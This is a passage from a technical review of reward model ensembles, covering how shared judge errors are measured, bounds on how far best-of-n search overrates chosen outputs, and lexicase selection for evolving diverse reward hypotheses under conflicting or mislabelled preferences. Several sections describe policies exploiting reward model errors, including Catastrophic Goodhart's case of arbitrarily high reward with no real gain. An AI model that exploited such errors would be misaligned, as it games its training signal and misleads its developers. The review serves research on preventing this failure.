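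In Hossain and colleagues' data, a panel mixing frontier and small judges lost to three frontier judges on one dataset and beat them on another. On RewardBench, a set of preference pairs with trusted labels, adding five small open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But three frontier judges from different companies reached 93.3% with an effective number of only 1.41, because each was right about 92% of the time, while the mixed panel's members averaged 78%. On the second dataset, about safety, the frontier judges were only slightly more accurate than the small ones, and the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% against 68.0% for the three frontier judges.

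Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. If the two accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, they accept the same false claim at a rate of

p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each have an error rate of 20% and the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.36, their joint error rate is 9.8%. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces the joint rate to 8.2%, while keeping r at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. In their tests, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 when one kind of classifier read the verdicts from the models' internal activations. The rate of shared false acceptances fell only slightly, from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them. With another kind of classifier, that rate was slightly higher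 across families than within them.

### What disagreement measures

In each row of the table above, the variance of the mean error and the disagreement add up to s². This follows from an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby proved in 1994 for squared error:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the members − variance of the members' scores

Increasing disagreement among members does not always reduce the ensemble's error, because the first term on the right of the identity can rise along with the second. This happens in the third ensemble, which has four times the disagreement of the first and a larger error. In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) extended the identity to several other loss functions and concluded that developers should manage diversity as one side of a trade-off instead of maximising it.

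In August 2026, Afrin and Shihab described this distinction geometrically. The errors of J members on one output form a list of J numbers, which splits into the average error, repeated J times, and each member's deviation from that average. Taking the ensemble's mean score cancels the deviations and leaves the average error. Disagreement depends only on the deviations, so it measures exactly the error that averaging cancels. The expected size of the disagreement is s² · (1 − r)(J − 1)/J, plus a term for any differences between the members' constants.

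Their proof that the scores alone cannot reveal shared error takes one line. Pick any function h of the outputs that averages zero. Add h to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error:

(q + h) + bⱼ + (eⱼ − h) = q + bⱼ + eⱼ

If all five members of an ensemble score a long answer one point above a short one, the long answer may be better by a point, or all five may overrate length by a point. The scores are the same in both cases, and so is every statistic computed from them. Adding members or changing the formula that combines their scores won't show which case is true.

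Measuring shared error requires outside information, and the obvious source is a stronger judge whose verdict stands in for true quality. Afrin and Shihab show that if the judge's verdict contains independent noise, that noise enters every member's measured error and looks exactly like shared error. In a simulation where the variance of the mean error was 0.625, a judge with noise of variance 1 produced an estimate of 1.626. With two judges whose errors were unrelated, the covariance between the two sets of measured errors gave an estimate of 0.623.

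Two such judges are hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, the correlation between their rankings was 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. In an early audit that used a single held-out reward model as the standard, four reward models from three families had an effective number of only about 1.5. Some of the error they appeared to share may have been error in the standard itself.

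Assumptions about how errors arise can also supply the missing information. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) fits a statistical model in which a few hidden factors drive all the judges' scores. It normally treats the strongest shared factor as quality and the rest as confounders such as verbosity. Across 12 public benchmarks, the method reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining judges. The assumption fails when a bias that all members share is stronger than their common response to quality, which is the case that matters most for a reward model ensemble. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings in such cases.

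Gorbett and colleagues instead use logic to detect shared errors. They give two models a claim and its opposite, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", where exactly one is true. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, and this can be detected without knowing which claim is true. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the check detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written verdicts, depending on the dataset.

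### How far search can exploit the remaining error

Best-of-n favours overrated outputs, because a high score is partly a sign of a large positive error. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a simple example in which a proposed change makes a system worse by h, and an unbiased test measures the effect with a standard deviation of h. If developers adopt the change only when the test shows a gain, the tests that lead to adoption overstate the effect by 1.53h on average.

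Afrin and Shihab bound the same effect for an ensemble. The policy writes K candidates (the n of best-of-n), and the ensemble's mean score picks one. Apart from the average of the members' constants, the expected amount by which the score overrates that output is at most

√(2v · log K)

where v is the variance of the mean error if the errors are normally distributed. The proof bounds the largest of the K errors, since the chosen output's error cannot exceed it. For any positive number λ, the expected largest error is at most (log K)/λ + λv/2, and choosing λ = √(2 · log K / v) makes this as small as possible. The expected loss in quality, compared with the best of the K candidates, is at most twice the bound.

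The bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 32 candidates to 1,000 raises it by 41%. With the variances from the table, the bound at 32 candidates is 2.17 for the similar ensemble and 1.58 for the diverse ensemble, which is equally accurate. The diverse ensemble's bound doesn't reach 2.17 until there are almost 700 candidates.

Typical values fall below the bound. If true quality is also normally distributed, with variance 1 and no relation to the errors, the best of 32 candidates has an expected quality 2.07 above the average.

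| Ensemble | Overrating of chosen output | True quality of chosen output |
|---|---|---|
| Similar members | 1.09 | 1.60 |
| Diverse and equally accurate | 0.64 | 1.78 |
| Diverse but less accurate | 1.14 | 1.58 |

Halving the error variance cuts the overrating by about 40% but raises the chosen output's quality by only 11%. A better ensemble may therefore look like a large or a modest improvement, depending on which figure a researcher reports.

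The theorem assumes that the members' scores are on a common scale, so that a point from one means the same as a point from another. It also assumes that their errors average zero over a stated distribution of candidates and are sub-Gaussian, meaning that very large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with a suitable variance. Errors on different candidates need not be independent.

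A measured variance does not guarantee that large errors are rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that if the errors have light tails and are unrelated to quality, optimising a reward with a KL penalty still improves quality. If the errors have heavy tails, so that huge errors are not rare enough, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward while its outputs are no better than the starting model's.

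The average correlation also doesn't show how often all members fail at once. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time and every pair is uncorrelated. All three could be wrong together on none of the questions, an eighth of them or a quarter. Chen (2026) proved in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlations don't, in general, determine how often all members fail together. All 67 language models he tested failed on the same 17 of 330 competition maths problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%.

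In reinforcement learning, the assumption most likely to fail is the one about how candidates are distributed. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero and stay sub-Gaussian conditional on the search history. Over thousands of training steps, a policy moves towards outputs that the reward models score too highly, and the errors on those outputs do not average zero. Afrin and Shihab say their result does not cover this case.

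### The audit of 31 ensembles

Afrin and Shihab then tested ensembles on GSM8K's school maths problems, using the known answers as the standard. Of their five public reward models, three were built on DeBERTa (an older and smaller kind of language model), one on Gemma and one on Mistral. A small language model wrote 32 candidate answers to each of 320 problems. They scored the candidates with all 31 subsets of the five reward models, and kept 120 problems for the final test. Trying every subset separates the effect of an ensemble's size from the effect of which models are in it.

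The full ensemble chose a correct answer on 2.8 percentage points more of the problems than the average single reward model did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Overrating fell by 0.107 on the audit's scale (interval 0.080 to 0.139). The gain in quality is barely distinguishable from zero, while the fall in overrating is clear, roughly as the normal model predicts.

They also compared six ways of using the five scores with 32 candidates.

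| Rule | Correct choices out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights chosen to minimise error variance | 13 |

No rule did reliably better than the plain mean. The top three beat it by a single problem, and the interval for their advantage runs from −1.7 to 4.2 percentage points. This is weak evidence that the rules are equally good, since a real improvement of a few points could have gone unnoticed. Every alternative except the error-minimising weights was worse than the mean on overrating, and the best single model was clearly worse.

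A very weak model with 360 million parameters wrote the answers. It solved 3% of the problems per attempt, and with 32 attempts at each it produced a correct answer to only 44 of the 120 test problems. The plain mean picked a correct answer for 12 of those 44. The reward models were therefore mostly comparing bad answers. A strong policy's answers are usually right or wrong in subtle ways, and ensemble members may share more of their errors on those. The audit also covers only one task in one language, with a fixed policy that was not trained against the ensemble. It supports the direction of the effects, but its percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

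Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn their theory into a guarantee that developers could compute from data, using 80 pairs of answers. The guarantee held but was useless, because the allowance for sampling uncertainty (about 0.61) was far larger than the estimated error variance (median 0.017). They estimated that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs.

### What makes diversity useful

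The variance and correlation in these formulas depend on which outputs are used to measure them, and for best-of-n the relevant outputs are answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared a language-model judge with reference scores on 5,000 prompts. The correlation was 0.47 across all answers but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because much of the overall agreement was about which prompts tended to get good answers. Choosing the answer the judge scored highest out of four captured 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought. Two reward models could similarly seem to make different errors across a whole dataset and still overrate the same answer to a given prompt.

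Optimisation also changes which outputs are relevant. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models shared a bias towards lists, which began to matter only once the policy had learned to write lists. Low correlation between reward models on recorded preferences is therefore not enough, and a test also has to include outputs from a policy already optimised against those models.

An ensemble has useful diversity if each member fits the preference data well and the members' errors have a low correlation on the outputs that optimisation will reach.

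## Lexicase selection and its record in genetic programming

Lexicase selection influences diversity only through the choice of parents, and does not measure how strongly candidates' errors correlate. Lee Spector introduced the method in 2012 for genetic programming, the branch of evolutionary computation that evolves computer programs. In genetic programming, a case is a test, such as an input paired with the output that a correct program returns. For reward hypotheses, a case can be one recorded preference, and a hypothesis passes if it gives the output the annotator chose a higher score than the other output.

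### How the filter chooses a parent

To choose one parent, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Put every candidate in a pool and shuffle the preferences into a random order.
2. Take the next preference. If some candidates in the pool pass it, remove those that fail. If they all fail, skip it.
3. If one candidate is left, make it the parent and stop.
4. Otherwise go back to step 2. If the preferences have run out, pick one of the remaining candidates at random.

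The algorithm shuffles the preferences again for each new parent. In the following example, three hypotheses compete on six preferences.

| Hypothesis | Preferences passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4/6 |
| B | 1, 5, 6 | 3/6 |
| C | 1, 2, 5 | 3/6 |

Suppose preference 5 comes first, followed by 3 and 2. Preference 5 removes A. B and C both fail preference 3, so the algorithm skips it. Preference 2 removes B, so C becomes the parent before the algorithm reaches preferences 1, 4 and 6.

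Preference 1 never affects the result, because all three hypotheses pass it. Each of the other five has a 1/5 chance of coming up before the other four. If it is 3 or 4, A wins at once, and if it is 6, B does. If it is 2, A and C remain, and whichever of 3, 4 and 5 comes next decides between them, so A wins two times in three. If it is 5, B and C remain, and each has an even chance. The probabilities are therefore

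A: 2/5 + 1/5 · 2/3 = 8/15

B: 1/5 + 1/5 · 1/2 = 3/10

C: 1/5 · 1/3 + 1/5 · 1/2 = 1/6

Selecting the hypothesis with the highest accuracy always returns A, whereas lexicase selection picks B or C in almost half of all draws. It picks B more often than C, although they are equally accurate, because only B passes preference 6, while C passes no preference that both A and B fail.

La Cava, Helmuth and colleagues (2017), in *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection*, give the general formula. With T cases left, a candidate's probability of selection is

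P(candidate) = (1/T) · Σ P(candidate, once case t has filtered the pool)

The sum is over the cases t on which the candidate is best or tied for best in the pool. A candidate alone in the pool has probability 1, and if several candidates remain when no cases are left, each is equally likely to be selected. Computing these probabilities exactly takes far too long for a large population, so evolutionary algorithms run the filter instead.

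### Why every parent is Pareto-optimal

Lexicase selection never picks a hypothesis E if the population contains another, D, that does at least as well on every preference and better on one. D survives every filter that E survives, so E is never the only one left. If a draw runs through all the preferences, the one on which D does better removes E. Every parent is therefore Pareto-optimal within the population, though a better hypothesis may exist outside it.

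La Cava and colleagues also prove that each parent is best, or tied for best, in the population on at least one case, because selection starts by keeping only the candidates with the lowest error on the first case in the shuffled order. Such candidates are at the corners of the Pareto front, the set of all Pareto-optimal candidates.

When every case is pass or fail, the second condition doesn't rule out any Pareto-optimal hypothesis that passes at least one case. If the cases it passes come first, only hypotheses that also pass all of them remain, and none of those can pass any other case, because the original hypothesis would then not be Pareto-optimal. With graded errors, the second condition can rule out a Pareto-optimal hypothesis, as this invented example shows.

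| Hypothesis | Error on case 1 | Error on case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 10 |
| Y | 10 | 0 |
| Z | 1 | 1 |

Z is Pareto-optimal and has by far the lowest total error, but it never becomes a parent because X is better on case 1 and Y is better on case 2. A candidate that ties for best on a case may never be selected either. La Cava and colleagues reprint an example from Spector's 2012 paper in which a Pareto-optimal candidate ties with three others on one case. On each remaining case, one of those three does better, so lexicase selection never picks it. Tournament selection, which draws a few candidates at random and takes the one with the lowest total error, would pick it 28% of the time with tournaments of two.

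Developers might want graded errors for reward hypotheses, because a pass does not record the gap between the two scores, which matters in reinforcement learning. The Bradley-Terry loss on each preference reflects that gap, but with this loss lexicase selection can favour hypotheses because their scores are on a larger scale. Multiplying all of a hypothesis's scores by 100 lowers its loss on every preference it passes and greatly raises it on those it fails. An average over all preferences would penalise the failures heavily, but lexicase selection may finish before it reaches one. Developers would have to put the hypotheses' scores on a common scale first.

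### Epsilon-lexicase selection

Exact ties are rare with graded errors, so the first case usually decides which candidate is selected. A candidate's probability of selection is then the share of cases on which it is best. La Cava and colleagues give an example with nine candidates whose average errors are identical. Four of them receive all the selections, even though two of the other five come within 0.2 of the lowest error on one case.

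Epsilon-lexicase selection relaxes the filter by keeping every candidate whose error is within ε of the lowest. The usual choice of ε for a case is the median absolute deviation of the candidates' errors e on it:

ε = median(|e − median(e)|)

The tolerance, ε, shrinks as the candidates' errors on a case become more alike. The static version computes the lowest error and ε once per generation from the whole population. The semi-dynamic version, which La Cava and colleagues recommend, updates the lowest error as the pool shrinks, and the dynamic version updates both. Under the semi-dynamic version, each of the nine candidates has a 5% to 20% chance of selection.

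A tolerance can also remove specialists. In the example with X, Y and Z, the formula gives ε = 1 for both cases. If case 1 comes first, X and Z survive, and case 2 then removes X. If case 2 comes first, Y and Z survive, and case 1 then removes Y. The compromise, Z, therefore becomes the parent every time under all three versions of epsilon-lexicase selection, whereas plain lexicase selection would have kept only the specialists, X and Y. The choice of ε therefore partly determines whether the members of a reward model ensemble are specialists.

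### Down-sampling and running cost

Evaluating every candidate on every case takes a lot of computation. Down-sampling evaluates each generation on a subset of the cases and uses the saved computation for more generations or a larger population. Random down-sampling draws a new subset each generation. Informed down-sampling tries to avoid redundant cases. It runs a small sample of the population on all the cases and treats two cases as similar if the same candidates solve both. It then builds the subset one case at a time, always adding the case least like those already in it.

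Sampling weakens the protection of rare abilities. If a candidate has an advantage on only two of 200 cases, a random 5% sample misses both in about 90% of generations.

To choose N parents using T cases, lexicase selection can require checking all N candidates on all T cases for each parent, so its worst-case running time grows with T · N². Tournament selection adds up each candidate's errors once, so its running time grows with T · N. Most lexicase draws end early, however. When La Cava and colleagues varied the population from 50 to 2,000 with 100 cases, the running time with epsilon-lexicase selection grew roughly in proportion to N^0.94. *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (2023) describes a faster approximation that solved programming problems about as often as the original.

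For reward hypotheses, scoring would probably take more compute than filtering. With 100 hypotheses and 50,000 preferences, each generation needs 10 million scores, since each hypothesis scores both outputs in every preference. If the hypotheses share a frozen language model and differ only in the last layer, the model needs to process each output just once, and the remaining computation is small.

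So many preferences also make selection less reliable. La Cava and colleagues calculate the chance that a given case comes first at least once in a generation as

1 − ((T − 1)/T)^N

The chance that a given case comes first in at least one selection is about one half with 1,433 cases and 1,000 selections, but 0.2% with 50,000 preferences and 100 selections. Being the only hypothesis to pass a single preference therefore does little to help it get selected. A hypothesis that alone passes 2% of the preferences receives at least two of the 100 selections on average, but may receive none in up to 13% of generations.

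### Success at writing programs

In 2015, Helmuth, Spector and Matheson tested lexicase selection on problems they called uncompromising, where a program must solve every case to count as a solution. *The Impact of Hyperselection on Lexicase Selection* (Helmuth, McPhee and Spector, 2016) reports that lexicase selection improved on tournament selection in tasks such as designing digital multipliers and reproducing `wc`, a command that counts the words in a file. It also did better in later studies that used a benchmark of problems from introductory programming courses.

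Boldi, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming*, report how often each method succeeded on six such problems. They ran each configuration 50 times per problem, with 200 training tests, a population of 1,000 and the same total number of program executions. A run succeeded only if its program also passed 1,000 unseen tests. Tournaments had 30 entrants, the number that worked best. The down-sampled runs used 10 of the 200 tests in each generation.

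| Problem | Tournament, all tests | Lexicase, all tests | Tournament, random sample | Lexicase, random sample | Tournament, informed sample | Lexicase, informed sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count Odds | 1 | 11 | 31 | 10 | 34 | 49 |
| Fizz Buzz | 0 | 5 | 4 | 32 | 7 | 45 |
| Fuel Cost | 0 | 22 | 28 | 40 | 37 | 41 |
| Small or Large | 11 | 16 | 37 | 42 | 41 | 38 |
| Middle Character | 4 | 16 | 17 | 30 | 10 | 26 |
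| Scrabble Score | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total out of 300 | 16 | 71 | 118 | 154 | 129 | 201 |

When both methods used all the tests, lexicase selection succeeded more than four times as often as tournament selection. With random samples, its lead was much smaller, and it fell well behind on Count Odds. Down-sampling alone raised tournament selection from 16 successes to 118, a bigger gain than switching to lexicase selection. Part of lexicase selection's advantage in older comparisons may therefore be due to tournament selection's inefficient use of its computing budget. Even so, lexicase selection with informed samples had the most successes by a wide margin.

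Boldi and colleagues also tried implicit fitness sharing, which still adds up a candidate's results but gives more weight to tests that few other candidates pass. It succeeded 16 times using all the tests, 83 times with random samples and 149 times with informed samples. This weighting helped when the samples were informed, but lexicase selection, which filters on one test at a time, helped more.

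### The part played by specialists

One successful run suggested why the filter might work. Its final generation contained 45 correct programs, all children of one parent. That parent and the grandparent both ranked in the worst quarter of their generations by total error, so tournament selection would almost certainly not have chosen either.

In 2019, Helmuth and colleagues tested whether such specialists matter. They used eight of the benchmark problems and a population of 1,000. Before choosing parents, they removed the candidates with the worst total error, keeping between 10% and 90% of the population in different runs. On all eight problems, lexicase selection found significantly fewer solutions as they removed more candidates. Tournament selection showed no such trend on any problem, and keeping only the best 10% significantly changed its number of solutions on just one.

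The filter also made populations less diverse on seven of the eight problems. On the eighth, where programs must compute the average of a list of numbers, diversity rose as the filter became stricter, up to the point where it kept only 30% of the population, but success still fell. The number of different behaviours in a population therefore doesn't fully explain the fall in success, and it also matters which candidates supply them.

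Specialists with very poor totals were a small minority of the parents. Without the filter, 7.9% of lexicase selection's choices came from the worse half of the population, compared with 3.3% under tournament selection. These few parents may matter a lot, as in the run with 45 solutions, but the strictest filters also removed many candidates with above-average totals.

Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector (2020), in *On the Importance of Specialists for Lexicase Selection*, modified tournament selection so that it could choose specialists. The modified version did better than ordinary tournament selection but not as well as lexicase selection, so specialists seem to explain only part of lexicase selection's advantage.

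### When one parent takes over

Lexicase selection can also concentrate reproduction in a single candidate, which the 2016 study calls hyperselection. In tournament selection with a population of 1,000 and tournaments of seven, the best candidate can expect about 0.7% of the selections. Under lexicase selection, a candidate that beats most of the others on nearly every case can receive far more, and Helmuth and colleagues saw single parents receive over 90%. On seven of nine problems, some candidate received at least 10% of a generation's selections at least once every 25 generations on average, whereas no candidate ever received as much as 5% under tournament selection.

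To test whether this concentration helped, they used lexicase selection to assemble a set of parents and then chose among them about as evenly as tournament selection would. Performance and diversity were about the same as with ordinary lexicase selection. They concluded that lexicase selection's strength comes from which candidates it selects rather than how often it selects them.

Someone evolving reward hypotheses could therefore probably limit each parent's share of the offspring without losing much. The limit would matter more for reward hypotheses than in genetic programming, where a run needs only one correct program. If 90% of a population of reward hypotheses are slightly altered copies of one parent, an ensemble drawn from it will mostly repeat that parent's errors.

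Down-sampling can improve the best solution while making the population less diverse, which would be a poor trade for an ensemble. In *Down-Sampled Epsilon-Lexicase Selection for Real-World Symbolic Regression Problems*, Geiger, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) found that down-sampling improved solution quality by up to 85% over ordinary epsilon-lexicase selection for the same number of evaluations, but also reduced diversity and led to high rates of hyperselection.

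### Symbolic regression

The record is weaker in symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits numerical data. La Cava and colleagues compared selection methods on eight datasets, with 50 runs of each. Plain lexicase selection did worse than tournament selection because errors were continuous, so one case usually decided each selection. A version of epsilon-lexicase selection did best on every dataset, but on two its advantage over deterministic crowding was not significant. Deterministic crowding is an older method for preserving variety in which a child competes only with the parent it most resembles.

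Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025), in *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, tested whether epsilon-lexicase selection keeps its advantage over tournament selection when both use down-sampling. They ran the methods on three families of synthetic problems and four real datasets over 2,000 generations. Epsilon-lexicase selection was clearly better on two of the synthetic families when each generation used all the cases. With 10% of the cases per generation, the two methods performed about equally well, and tournament selection took around 40% less time.

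Down-sampling also brought the two methods to similar levels of diversity, making populations much more varied under tournament selection and less varied under epsilon-lexicase selection. A plausible reason is that a changing sample favours different candidates in different generations, much as a changing order of cases favours different candidates in different draws. De Melo, Vargas and Banzhaf (2019), in *Batch Tournament Selection for Genetic Programming*, had already reported that a hybrid of tournament and lexicase selection ran up to 25 times faster than lexicase selection on regression problems, with almost no difference in diversity or performance.

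The 2025 study is not conclusive, even for regression. *Automating Parent Selection Configuration in Genetic Programming with Agentic AI* (Hernandez, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger comparison by Geiger's group, which tested 18 combinations of selection and sampling on 26 regression problems. Epsilon-lexicase selection with random down-sampling did best overall. According to the 2025 study, lexicase selection still appears to be ahead in program synthesis.

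### Selection rules written by language models

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Parent Selection in Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can write better selection rules. Eight models each wrote ten rules from a short description of the task. The researchers ran all 80 rules on 12 regression datasets and measured R², the share of variation in the data that the evolved formula explains. The table gives medians.

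| Selection rule | Training data | Held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament selection | 0.817 | 0.597 |
| Automatic lexicase selection | 0.864 | 0.643 |
| Best of the 80 written rules on that data | 0.880 | 0.637 |

Kimi K2.5 wrote the rule with the best training score. The rule combines each formula's error with a measure of its novelty, and as the run proceeds it gives more weight to cases on which the candidates' errors vary most. It then holds a tournament on the combined score. But none of Kimi K2.5's rules scored above 0.606 on held-out data, so the training score overstated this rule's quality. Stronger language models have appeared since these tests and may write better rules.

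Hernandez and colleagues asked a language-model agent to choose and code a selection method. When GPT-5 mini could search nine research papers on parent selection, it wrote epsilon-lexicase selection in all 126 attempts. On six regression problems, its code performed about as well as a standard version and generally better than tournament selection. Several of the nine papers introduce or extend lexicase methods, so the agent's choice is not independent evidence that those methods are best. Three other models always wrote tournament selection when they could not search the papers.

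### From program tests to preferences

Lexicase selection can be applied to reward hypotheses with little change. Any method that records a pass or failure for each case separately can use the filter, and the proof that parents are Pareto-optimal does not depend on what the cases are. The evidence of better performance is harder to transfer because it is strongest for programs, whose tests are exact and can all be passed at once.

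In program synthesis, a specialist is useful because its descendants may include a program that passes every test. When people's preferences contradict one another, as they often do, no reward hypothesis can pass them all, and the specialists may themselves be the best result available. Annotators also make mistakes, and lexicase selection can favour a hypothesis for passing a mislabelled preference as well as for passing one that reflects a rare but real need.

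Studies of genetic programming also measure a different kind of diversity from what an ensemble needs. They usually report the share of candidates with distinct outputs or errors on the training cases. Two reward hypotheses that disagree on one preference in 200 would count as fully distinct, even if they shared every serious error. This measure does not show whether their errors correlate on outputs that a policy reaches through optimisation.

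Finally, a genetic programming run returns its best program, whereas an ensemble has to combine its members. In the example, at least one of A, B and C is right about each of the six preferences. But a majority vote is right only on preferences 1, 2 and 5, while A alone is right on four. On the other three preferences, only one hypothesis is right, so it is outvoted. Developers who keep specialists therefore need a way to tell which one to trust on a given output, such as knowing whose preferences each specialist fits.

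## Lexicase selection when preferences conflict or are mislabelled

Developers can only choose among the specialists that survive to the end of the run. Lexicase selection gives each specialist some chance of becoming a parent, but one that is never selected in a generation leaves no offspring. When preferences conflict, the lost specialist may have been the only one that served a particular group of people.

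### The survival threshold

Shahbandegan and Dolson (2024), in *On the robustness of lexicase selection to contradictory objectives*, worked out how often lexicase selection has to pick a specialist for it to survive. Let P be the chance that one draw picks the specialist, S the size of the population (and so the number of draws per generation) and G the number of generations it has to last. All S draws miss it with probability (1 − P)^S, so it survives G generations with probability

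(1 − (1 − P)^S)^G

Setting this equal to a required survival probability t and solving for P gives the threshold:

P = 1 − (1 − t^(1/G))^(1/S)

Shahbandegan and Dolson use t = 0.5. The exact value matters little when S and G are large, because survival goes from very unlikely to almost certain within a narrow range of P. These are the results for 1,000 candidates and 100 generations.

| Chance of selection per draw | Chance of lasting 100 generations |
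|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.02% |
| 0.5% | 51% |
| 1% | 99.6% |

The threshold is close to log(1.44 · G)/S, so doubling the population halves it, while a longer run raises it only slowly. Over 100 generations, a specialist at the threshold is selected about five times per generation on average. It is still not selected at all in about 0.7% of generations, which gives it roughly an even chance of dying out during the run.

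### A test with 100 contradictory objectives

Shahbandegan and Dolson checked the formula against an experiment that Hernandez, Lalejini and Dolson published in 2022. Each candidate was a list of 100 numbers, one for each of 100 objectives. A candidate's largest number became its score on that objective, and its other 99 scores were zero. No candidate could do well on two objectives, so covering all 100 took 100 kinds of specialist.

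With a population of 512 and 50,000 generations, lexicase selection kept top-scoring specialists for about 40 objectives. Non-dominated sorting, an older method that selects directly for Pareto-optimality, kept them for about 90. According to the formula, a given specialist has a 50% chance of lasting 50,000 generations when about 46 kinds compete, and all of them have a 50% chance of lasting when about 35 compete. The observed 40 is between these two predictions, which supports the view that population size limited how many specialists lexicase selection kept.

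In *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis*, Hernandez, Saini and Moore (2024) repeated the test with populations of 50 to 5,000 and the same total number of evaluations. Only the population of 5,000 brought all 100 kinds of specialist close to the maximum score in every run. But on a separate test with a single best solution, populations of 50 and 100 improved fastest, while those of 1,000 and 5,000 ran out of evaluations before reaching it. A population large enough to keep many specialists therefore takes longer to improve them.

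They also duplicated some cases. If the cases are a, a, b, b, c and d, then a and b each come first in a third of draws, and c and d each come first in a sixth. As they added duplicates, populations perfected fewer specialists. The same imbalance arises when one group of annotators supplies many more preferences than another. A hypothesis that serves a group with 1% of the preferences should get roughly 1% of the selections. That is more than it would get from selection on average accuracy, but much less than a large group's hypothesis gets.

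Epsilon-lexicase selection, which also keeps candidates within a tolerance of the best score, handles contradictory objectives less well than plain lexicase selection. Shahbandegan and Dolson simulated a harsher problem, in which each point gained on one objective lowers the score on every other by a point. With a fixed tolerance, epsilon-lexicase selection needed a larger population relative to the number of objectives than plain lexicase selection did. Adjusting the tolerance to the spread of scores helped, but plain lexicase selection still did slightly better.

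To look for a reason, they mapped which populations could follow from one another in a small case with 30 candidates and five objectives. Plain lexicase selection improved steadily. With a tolerance of 1, the search got stuck in a loop, and with a tolerance of 2 it could also lose progress. They do not consider this a full explanation, and they describe the problem as a worst case because a large set of real objectives is unlikely to conflict completely.

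### How large a group has to be

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used a population of 1,000 and 100 generations for language models, which puts the formula's threshold at 0.496%. Suppose there are D mutually opposed preferences and each hypothesis excels on only one. Each hypothesis then wins 1/D of the draws, so any given one will probably die out once D exceeds about 200. To keep all of them at once, D can be at most about 104.

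Preference datasets are far larger than that, so a hypothesis persists only if it serves a large enough group. The table applies the formula to 50,000 preferences, assuming that a group's hypothesis wins whenever one of the group's preferences comes first.

| Population | Generations | Threshold | Preferences the group must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 4.9% | about 2,430 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.50% | about 250 |
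| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.72% | about 360 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 0.10% | about 50 |

These calculations are rough because later preferences in the shuffle also filter the pool. If every hypothesis passes 900 of 1,000 preferences and the other 100 are mutually opposed, each of the 100 specialists has a 1% chance of selection per draw instead of 0.1%. The chance can also be lower than estimated, because a group's preference may leave several hypotheses in the pool, and the group's own hypothesis then has to survive the later preferences too.

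The formula also assumes that offspring keep their parent's abilities and that the rest of the population stays the same. In practice, random variation can destroy a rare ability or occasionally recreate a lost one.

### Wrong labels

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that the best policy for each group is Pareto-optimal on everyone's preferences, but only "in a completely noiseless setting".

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a tool to flag suspicious labels in five public datasets. It flagged between 1.4% and 6.1% of the labels in three of them, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. Some of the flagged labels in HH-RLHF and SHP probably reflect real disagreement rather than errors. HH-RLHF, for example, combines preferences for helpful answers with preferences for harmless ones, and these can conflict.

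Suppose a quarter of the labels are wrong, as in Coste and colleagues' noise experiments. A correct hypothesis fails every wrong label, and the filter removes it if any rival left in the pool passes. If there is always such a rival, the correct hypothesis survives ten preferences with probability 0.75^10, or about 6%. Ten is realistic, since ten preferences that each halve the pool reduce 1,000 hypotheses to about one. Draws can also be longer. Helmuth and colleagues found in 2019 that a draw often used less than a quarter of the tests, but with 200 tests that could still mean nearly 50.

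The danger comes from rivals that are almost correct, not from the 6% chance itself. That chance is more than ten times the survival threshold for a population of 1,000, and a hypothesis that guesses at random survives ten preferences only 0.1% of the time.

In an invented example, 25 of 100 labels are wrong, and the correct hypothesis passes the other 75. It has 25 rivals, each a near-copy that passes a different one of the wrong labels but fails a different one of the right ones. All 26 hypotheses pass 75 preferences, so selection on average accuracy treats them equally. Under lexicase selection, the correct hypothesis wins only if, for every rival, the right label that the rival fails comes up before the wrong label that it passes. The chance of this is the same as that of winning 25 coin flips in a row, about 1 in 34 million. If a rival passed a wrong label without failing any of the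 right ones, the correct hypothesis would no longer be Pareto-optimal and could never become a parent.

Each competing hypothesis is only slightly wrong, but its descendants can fit more wrong labels and gain the same advantage each time, so selection favours hypotheses that memorise noise.

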